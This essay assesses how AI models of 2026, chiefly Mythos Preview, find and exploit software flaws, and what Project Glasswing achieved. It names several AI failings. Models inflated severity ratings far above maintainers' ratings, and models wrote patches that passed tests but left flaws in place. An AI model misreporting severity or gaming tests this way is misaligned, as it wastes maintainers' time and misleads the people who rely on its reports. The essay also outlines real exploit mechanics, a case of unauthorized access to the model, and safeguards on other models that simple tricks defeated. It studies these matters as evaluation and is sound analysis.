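In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index that mostly measures exploit development. It drew a trend line through models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the trend each new model was. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about 7 months ahead, so a model on the trend would have reached its score around November. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

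Both of Epoch's estimates are rough, with overlapping 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The index is stronger evidence of a large jump over the models on sale in early April than of any particular lead over GPT-5.5, although Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploits.

The index also does not independently confirm the tests it combines. Much of Mythos Preview's gain came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, a benchmark Anthropic developed with outside collaborators. Outsiders ran the model on only one of these four, AISI's ranges. Epoch also made judgments of its own. For example, it scaled up the ExploitGym scores because the benchmark's designers thought that only 60–70% of the flaws could let an attacker run code. Mythos Preview's score is probably a little lower because Epoch could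 not include the newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", for which AISI had not published an average score.

SCONE-bench measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues updated it with 12 real thefts reported after 1 January 2026, later than any of the tested models' training data, which largely rules out memorized exploits. Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. But the published comparison covers only Anthropic's own models, and with so few contracts, one or two valuable ones can largely determine the total. The models also had to find the flaws themselves, so the result reflects skill at finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

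Most of this evidence came out after Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April. At that point the public had only the Firefox test, a few saturated benchmarks and a page of results from unnamed outside testers. AISI published its first report six days later and its results for the partners' version in May, when ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the updated SCONE-bench also appeared. It was reasonable for critics to reserve judgment in the second week of April, even though the later tests largely supported Anthropic's position.

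### Models of late 2026

The lead did not last. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classed it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Neither AISI nor Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could do either against well-defended targets in general.

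OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview had fully exploited fewer than half the flaws in the test's main variant. The two results are not strictly comparable. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and turned off the safeguards that customers face. OpenAI also warned that its model might have seen some of these old flaws before.

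That warning seems to have been justified. When OpenAI used a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the score was 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may simply be harder, but the drop is a reason to treat every high score on old, public flaws with some caution, including Mythos Preview's. On ExploitGym, noze reports 42.4% for Astra, compared with Mythos Preview's 157 of 898, or 17.5%. Even allowing for differences in how the companies ran the test, Astra was probably far ahead.

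Irregular, an outside company, found a similar jump between two OpenAI models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

Anthropic's own models also improved. Epoch lists scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. On 1 September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, with filters that block the riskier requests.

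## Did it find flaws that other tools would have missed?

Anthropic also claimed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws. This claim matters less for judging the danger, because Cheng and colleagues were more worried about exploits, but it matters a lot for Project Glasswing. If models already on sale could find the same flaws, defenders didn't need special access to start repairing their software.

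Mythos Preview certainly found many real flaws. It is much harder to tell how many of them another model would have found with the same money and effort, because nearly all the evidence comes from comparing searches that differed in both.

### The old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux

Anthropic's best-known example is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked whether the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, so an attacker could report a range that started about two billion (2³¹) away from the real numbers.

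OpenBSD compared two such numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. When the numbers were 2³¹ apart, the subtraction overflowed and the result had the wrong sign. OpenBSD therefore treated the attacker's number as both below the gap and above every byte the receiver had acknowledged, which should be impossible. It then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

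The missing check is harmless by itself, so finding the flaw required reasoning about several pieces of code together. Carlini and colleagues found it in one of a thousand runs. That run cost less than $50, but they pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. A fairer figure is the total for all thousand runs, just under $20,000, which also paid for several dozen other findings.

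The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is in a decoder that divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. In the table, the number 65,535 means "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that the slice numbered 65,535 matches the marker. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighboring block as real and writes outside its memory. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, presumably because they had never tried a frame with that many slices.

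The Linux example is mainly evidence of exploit development, because the model combined several flaws to take full control of a machine. But the ability to combine flaws is also useful to defenders. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview build serious attacks out of minor flaws, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

People and automated testing tools had missed these flaws for years, but that doesn't show that other language models would have missed them, because hardly anyone had used language models to search that code. AISLE, the security company whose test LeCun and other critics cited, had been using a range of existing models since mid-2025 and had already found flaws more than 25 years old in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Anthropic's announcement gave no comparison for its three examples, such as the result of a thousand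 runs of Opus 4.6 over the same code.

Carlini and colleagues extrapolated that the "thousands" of other findings included more than a thousand critical flaws, but no human had yet checked most of the findings. Elsewhere in the same post, they called them "potential vulnerabilities", which is more accurate.

Most were probably genuine bugs, though. Carlini and colleagues mainly described memory errors, which they could confirm with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. They had not yet had a false alarm in FFmpeg. But this check had worked just as well for Opus 4.6, whose 112 bug reports to Mozilla all proved real, so it isn't an advantage specific to Mythos Preview. A real bug may also be unimportant, and Carlini and colleagues did not consider even their FFmpeg example critical.

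### AISLE's test with small models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described how AISLE tested small, cheap models on two of the flaws Anthropic showcased, the OpenBSD flaw and the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. He did not test the FFmpeg or Linux flaws.

For FreeBSD, Fort gave eight models the single faulty function and told them that its input, including a length an attacker could choose, came from the network. The models had no tools and answered in one attempt. All eight detected that a long message would overflow a fixed-size space in memory. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, cost 11 cents per million tokens.

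The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model in the same family, recovered the whole explanation, and it proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, recovered part of the explanation. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concluded that skill at security work is "jagged", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

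The obvious objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part of the search. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened the models' task to finding a "needle with two pieces of straw" rather than a needle in a haystack. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models had hints about what kind of bug to look for. One hint was to consider "wraparound behavior", which the OpenBSD flaw depends on. Fort acknowledged both points and called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

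He replied that a good system would isolate the code anyway. Small models are cheap enough to run on every function in a program, and he argued that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere would find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Anthropic's system also narrowed the search, by ranking files by how likely they were to contain flaws and assigning each run a different file. But Mythos Preview could read the rest of the program and run it to test suspected flaws, and it was given no hint about the type of flaw.

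Another reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, which Fort had not tested, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code. In 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there, often on the false grounds that the length could be negative. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three of its runs.

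### How many false alarms can people check?

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A tool checks every function and catches 8 of the 10. The number of false alarms depends on how often the tool wrongly reports one of the 9,990 sound functions. If a person needs two hours to check each report, the results look like this:

| False-alarm rate | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real | Hours of checking |
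|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8 | about 100 | 7% | about 220 |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 10 | 44% | about 36 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, one person would need about six months of full-time work to find the eight real flaws among the reports. At 0.1%, the same person would finish within a week. The two tools catch flaws equally well, so a test that used only faulty code, like Fort's first one, would not show the difference between them.

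Now suppose a cheap tool with a 5% false-alarm rate finds all 10 flaws, while an expensive one with a 0.1% rate finds 8. The cheap tool's owner has to check about 510 reports and the expensive tool's owner 18. Finding each of the two extra flaws means checking nearly 250 more reports, which takes about 500 hours. A lower price per token doesn't make up for that work unless a machine does the checking.

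The small models' false-alarm rate on a whole program is unknown. Their 12 errors in 18 runs would imply more than 6,000 false alarms here, but a newly repaired function looks a lot like a faulty one, and most functions are easier to dismiss.

Fort answered that the system around the model has to remove the false alarms, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If a second stage removes 98% of the 500 false alarms and keeps every real flaw, the cheap tool does as well as the precise one. For memory errors, that stage can try to write an input that crashes the program. But writing such an input is close to the first step of building an exploit, so a stronger model probably helps most there. Epoch AI gives this as part of the reason Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

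AISLE had results from complete searches as well as from isolated functions. By April, other people had validated more than 180 of its findings across more than 30 projects. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, later counted three publicly recorded flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same FreeBSD release cycle, after developers had patched the showcase flaws. AISLE sells this service and chose which comparisons to publish, but its record is still good evidence that a well-built system could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. It is not good evidence that small models found them, because AISLE used many models, including Anthropic's.

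### Why Firefox had 271 flaws and curl had one

The most impressive evidence for Mythos Preview comes from Firefox. In one release, Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Two versions later, it fixed 271 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In one published example, which resembles the FFmpeg flaw, a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit number. Automated testing had missed this for years.

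However, Mozilla had also changed its methods. After Anthropic sent it the first set of flaws in February, Mozilla built its own system for running models on the browser's code, with many searches in parallel and automatic tests to discard claims that the model couldn't reproduce. Mozilla had already used that system with Opus 4.6 to find many unknown flaws before it got Mythos Preview. It credits both better models and better methods for the improvement, and says that newer models made every stage of the system work better. It didn't publish a comparison of the two models using the same system and the same amount of searching.

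Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, Mythos Preview found about a third of another 111, for a total of roughly 308. Other AI models found about another third of the 111, or roughly 37, but Mozilla was presumably running Mythos Preview much more by then. Opus 4.6 had searched earlier and already found some of the easier flaws, which counts in Mythos Preview's favor.

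curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had a very different result. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so someone who had access ran a scan for him. The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and very few of those were mistaken.

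Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had, though he said it might do better on other code.

Firefox and curl are very different tests. Firefox is much larger and has to run programs from any website a user visits, while curl has about 176,000 lines of code. Mozilla searched for weeks with a system designed for its own browser, and curl got one scan. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, leading to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

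The two projects don't count flaws the same way either. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether anyone could exploit it. Stenberg's team rejects reports of behavior it has documented, and the scan found no memory errors in curl that counted as vulnerabilities. Some of Mozilla's 271 flaws might not have counted under a stricter standard.

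Curl had many more flaws than Mythos Preview found, although in May it was reasonable to hold the view, reported by SecurityWeek, that the result reflected the project's good security more than any limitation of Mythos. By the end of May, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). The June release fixed a record 18. AISLE (2026) had found six of them, including one that had been in curl since March 2001 and was therefore almost certainly there when Mythos Preview scanned the code.

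It happened again in August. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had no findings listed either. Fort (2026) reported in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then sent 29 reports, and that within days curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort called the result "six to zero" but didn't say how much each side had spent on searching. AISLE's task was harder in one respect, because the others had already searched the code. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for another 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first of high severity since 2023.

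Epoch AI had suggested in June that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found in curl. That may be true for the scan as it was set up in May, but the later discoveries show how much a scan can miss. They also make curl weak evidence about the model's limits, since a longer search or a better system might have found more.

Even good systems sent curl many reports that were not vulnerabilities. The team accepted one in five from the Mythos Preview scan and about one in five from AISLE in August. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which scans open-source projects, sent 45 reports. Stenberg said the team accepted five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model OSS-Scanner uses. Curl had also recently raised its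 standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

Most of these reports described real bugs, but somebody still had to read each one, decide whether an attacker could use the bug and, if so, write a patch and a public warning. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. For a small team like curl's, a tool that can tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug may be more valuable than one that finds a few more of each.

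### Vulnerability counts and extra spending

To look for an effect across the software industry, Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded each month. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected the figures to rise further, because organizations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

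The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but Epoch warned that spending had risen at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own defensive program, Daybreak. If a company that normally spends $100,000 a month and finds 100 serious flaws spent $362,000 with the same tool, it would find 362 at the same cost per flaw, which matches the increase Epoch measured for May. But it would probably find fewer flaws per extra dollar as the easy ones ran out, so spending would have to rise even more to explain the whole increase without a better tool.

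Discoveries had also begun to rise before Anthropic announced the model. Mozilla fixed 60 to 70 security flaws a month in February and March, more than double its usual number. Stenberg says the flood of good reports began around March. By late May, curl was receiving them at twice the 2025 rate, and most of the people sending them presumably had no access to Mythos Preview. So part of the increase in April and May would probably have happened without it.

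Epoch's count also depends on how organizations record flaws. It counted CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalog of vulnerabilities, and one entry can cover many flaws. Mozilla put 316 internally discovered bugs from a single Firefox release under three CVE numbers. A count like Epoch's could miss most of the flaws found in a very productive search, or rise because an organization started recording flaws separately.

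### A test with equal budgets

A fair experiment would give every model the same budget to search the same versions of a varied set of programs. The budget would have to include the time people spend checking reports, or a cheap model with many false alarms would look better than it is. Reviewers shouldn't know which model produced each report. Each model should run both in a common system and in the best system its supporters can build, because the results from curl suggest that the system matters a great deal. The experiment would then compare how many distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities each model found per dollar, and how many of them no other model found.

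Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Epoch AI noted in June that the best models had reached nearly the maximum score on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

The closest evidence is a test that Carlini and colleagues ran on about a thousand open-source projects. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the programs, and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest grades, a few in the next two, and ten in the highest, which means full control of the program.

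The models had the same number of runs, but Mythos Preview had a larger budget because it cost several times as much per token as Opus 4.6. Suppose one Mythos Preview run cost as much as five Opus 4.6 runs, and Opus 4.6 caused 260 crashes on its first pass. If each further pass found half as many new crashes as the one before, Opus 4.6 would reach about 504 after five passes, still fewer than Mythos Preview's 595. If each found 60% as many, it would reach about 599, roughly matching Mythos Preview. The test didn't include repeated passes, so we can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. More passes would be much less likely to close the gap in the highest grade, but that grade measures skill at exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

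Mozilla may be in the best position to run a better comparison. Its system lets it swap one model for another, and it now knows of hundreds of flaws in the Firefox versions from early 2026. It could give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same budget on one of those versions and count how many of the known flaws each one finds. Both models existed before Mozilla published most of the fixes, so neither could rely on memory.

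## What the head start achieved

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before comparable models became generally available or reached attackers. Defenders got that time, but they found far more flaws than they fixed, at least in open-source software, where outsiders can count the repairs. The partners may have done better with their own products, but few figures are public.

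### When the head start began and ended

In February, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview to search open-source code. On 7 April, it wrote that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks", so the first partners probably got it in March.

The end of the head start is harder to date, because comparable models arrived in stages and the first ones had filters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on some exploit tests, appeared within weeks. On 30 April Sam Altman announced that a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to selected defenders, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). The ordinary version blocked plain requests for exploits when Wang and colleagues tested it, so it probably didn't help unskilled attackers much. Anthropic's Fable 5, which also had filters, followed on 9 June.

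GLM-5.3 was different because anyone could run it on their own machines, and simple tricks defeated its safeguards. The US government published its assessment of the model on 17 September. If the head start ended that day, how long it lasted for each organization depended heavily on when that organization got access to Mythos Preview.

| Group | Earliest access | Time before 17 September |
|---|---|---|
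| First partners | March or early April | 163 days or more |
| About 150 more organizations | 2 June | 107 days at most |
| Business customers scanning their code with Mythos 5 | 21 August | 27 days |

Even these figures are a little generous, because GLM-5.3 was available before the government finished testing it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the June expansion, which covered organizations in more than 15 countries and added industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A head start should protect organizations like these, but they had less than the 135 days Anthropic normally allowed before publishing a flaw's details. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting, and a US government order cut off Mythos 5 for part of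 June.

Customers in the last group never used the model directly. From 21 August, a product named Claude Security ran Mythos 5 on their code and gave them a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask it for an exploit. Such a product lets a company serve many more defenders without trusting each of them with the model. Claude Security might have helped more if it had launched in April instead of four weeks before GLM-5.3's assessment.

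### Unauthorized users on the first day

At least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reports that one of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained by breaching Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks after the announcement.

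Anthropic told reporters it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's systems, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). VKTR reported that, as of late April, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had shut the group out or whether anyone in it had tried the model's offensive abilities.

The wording of Anthropic's statement suggests that the company may have learned of the problem from journalists. This could have happened because its classifiers looked for dangerous requests and might not have noticed an intruder who asked for harmless things.

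David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He may have been thinking that the risk grows with the number of organizations. If each of 50 organizations had a hypothetical 1% chance of a leak in a given month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%, and with 200 organizations it would be about 87%. The June expansion protected more software but also gave intruders more places to try. But the group got in through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so a more careful choice of partners would not have stopped it.

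Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that is a guess. An intelligence service is certainly more capable than a chat group, but this group had a contractor among its members. The incident shows that Anthropic's control over access was imperfect from the start, but not that attackers used the model. The reports describe people using it through a vendor's system, which Anthropic could cut off, rather than stealing a copy.

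### How Fable 5 handled risky requests

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to partners that already had Mythos Preview. Filters blocked Fable 5's answers to requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity or biology, and in most cases Opus 4.8, an older and less powerful model, answered instead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

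If a programmer at the dental booking firm asks Fable 5 to redesign the calendar, Fable 5 does the work. If the programmer asks for an exploit that gets past the login page, a classifier should catch the request and pass it to Opus 4.8. Attackers get Fable 5's full skill only when the classifier misses a request, but the same limit applies to legitimate testers.

Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Customers can infer that the filters would seldom interrupt them, but the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, admitted that the filters might block some harmless requests at first.

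On 2 June, only a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that general access to Mythos-level capabilities needed highly robust safeguards that it and all other developers "have yet to develop". Penn told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

Part of the explanation may be that Fable 5 avoided the hardest problem, which is letting defenders use a model's hacking skill while stopping criminals who make very similar requests. A filter can be much cruder if it sends nearly all risky security work to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic confirmed that Fable 5 blocked "dual-use cyber work", meaning work that could serve either attack or defense. So the public got most of the new model's abilities, but not the ones that had worried Anthropic most.

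If 95% of sessions never needed the risky abilities, most customers waited nine weeks for benefits that had little to do with hacking. That makes selling a filtered model in April look more attractive. The delay makes sense only if the filters improved a lot in those weeks.

### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. It thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

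Anthropic gave no total for the partners' fixes, but it said that Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The clearest success is Mozilla, which fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes the results on a dashboard. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for Mythos Preview and its other models:

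| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw, checked or not |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | About 17% of those discovered |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Includes known bugs and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these had no outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
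| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Anthropic doesn't track this |

The security company VulnCheck used the public ledger of individual findings behind this dashboard to argue that the project had disappointed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Together these make 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total.

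The two sources count fixes differently. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared them and found that the 217 are part of Anthropic's 629. Maintainers had released fixes for all 629, but the ledger listed only 217 as "fixed", presumably because Anthropic changes the status when it publishes the details.

VulnCheck's most damaging claim is that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between early September and November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, which means the broader count rose by 208. That is still slow compared with the nearly 12,000 new findings Anthropic added over the same period.

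By May, partners had found 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own products. The 217 fixes are for open-source flaws of any severity that Anthropic had found and marked as fixed by November. Because the two counts cover different software, dividing one by the other, which gives about 2%, doesn't show what share of the flaws defenders repaired. As Cornelißen points out, the count of fixes also leaves out repairs that companies like Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products.

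Dividing the 217 by all 37,966 discoveries, as VulnCheck did, is also misleading. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, and some of the discoveries will turn out to be false alarms. Poireault makes a similar mistake when he writes that the 4,866 reported flaws were "almost 13%" of 5,276. They were about 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of the 37,966.

A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws with a patch. It was 6% on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures posted on the security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November it was 12%.

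Many of the November reports were recent, so the older ones are more informative. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and can miss fixes that maintainers release quietly. It could also be higher, because some of the patches were surely for flaws reported later.

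Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had found were therefore still unpatched when attackers got GLM-5.3. This seriously weakens the argument that early access would let defenders repair enough software in time. The partners may have fixed a much larger share of the flaws in their own products, but they haven't published the evidence needed to show it.

Counting the fixes can also understate their value. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. With a forged certificate, a criminal could run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Fixing this flaw may have protected more people than fixing hundreds of bugs in obscure programs.

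### Why repairs were slow

The model found flaws faster than people could process them. Anthropic paid six outside firms to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, but they could not keep up. In May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed, serious flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This may understate the usual time, because the average presumably covers only flaws already patched. Six weeks after the announcement, it could not yet include a flaw that would take six months to patch.

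Delay also gave attackers more time to find the flaws. Garrity found that developers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so either the developers or somebody else had found them independently. An attacker might have found them too. These cases support Anthropic's fear that others would find the flaws, but they are also a reason not to leave thousands of findings in a queue.

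Anthropic tried to clear the queue by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. By 8 October it had sent nearly 5,000, according to Poireault, but on 2 November the dashboard listed only 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports had turned out to duplicate the company's own findings. Some maintainers had therefore received the same bug more than once. The curl project now takes low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it gets so many.

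Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every flaw before reporting it and includes a proof with each report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and developers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own work, and 120 flaws are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, his results suggest that maintainers will fix most reported flaws if the reports are few and well prepared.

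Companies also patch flaws faster when the code is their own. Anthropic said customers had used Opus 4.7 in Claude Security to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times the number patched in Anthropic's open-source search by November. Opus 4.7 was generally available and less capable than Mythos Preview, but it could still help a great deal when someone had the staff and authority to make repairs. This weakens the claim that defenders needed special access.

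Many partners have Mythos Preview write the patches, but this works less well than one might hope with other models. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on repairing six complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an exploit without also changing how the program behaved. Sometimes they added code that passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. The test was small and did not include Mythos Preview, but the result explains why an engineer still needs to check each patch.

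Once a patch is released, users have to install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. The Atlantic Council noted that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

Installing patches quickly can also cause trouble. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft, the US aviation authority, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes" (Backus, 2026, *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come*).

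McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a more specific explanation from three anonymous sources. Bank executives and the NSA had reportedly told members of Congress that the outages resulted from attempts to close security gaps that AI models had found. If the report is right, the rush to patch these gaps grounded flights and closed bank accounts for a while, which is one of the harms of finding so many flaws at once.

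### How serious were the flaws?

Anthropic usually described its results in terms of high and critical flaws, but Claude and the maintainers often disagreed about which flaws were that severe. Garrity compared their ratings of the same findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

Claude rated nine in ten of the flaws in Garrity's comparison as serious, but as of May it had given that rating to only 27% of all its discoveries (6,202 of 23,019). Anthropic sent the worst-looking flaws to reviewers and maintainers first, so they dominate any sample of flaws with a maintainer's rating. The gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' is still real, because both were judging the same flaws.

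For the May sample, outside firms and Anthropic assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62.4%, as high or critical. In April, the contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The May sample is nearly nine times as large, so it should carry more weight.

Maintainers often know things that a model may overlook. A flaw in the booking program's monthly report, for example, is much less serious if only the firm's owner can open that page. Maintainers may also have reason to play down faults in their own software. Garrity suspected that the model had applied generic standards without an expert's instructions.

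The people who are already the bottleneck decide what to fix first by severity, so exaggerated ratings waste their time. Such ratings also make the partners' count of ten thousand flaws harder to interpret, because Anthropic did not say who had rated those flaws. If the partners mostly accepted the model's ratings, the number of truly serious flaws could be several thousand lower.

Garrity had a similar complaint about accuracy. Anthropic's share of confirmed findings rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November, even though Anthropic marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even when someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. The figure therefore shows that the model seldom reported bugs that didn't exist, but not that 94% of its reports were useful. Schneier had already called the data "fishy" in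 June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, and noted that developers had patched almost none of the flaws.

### Attacks since April

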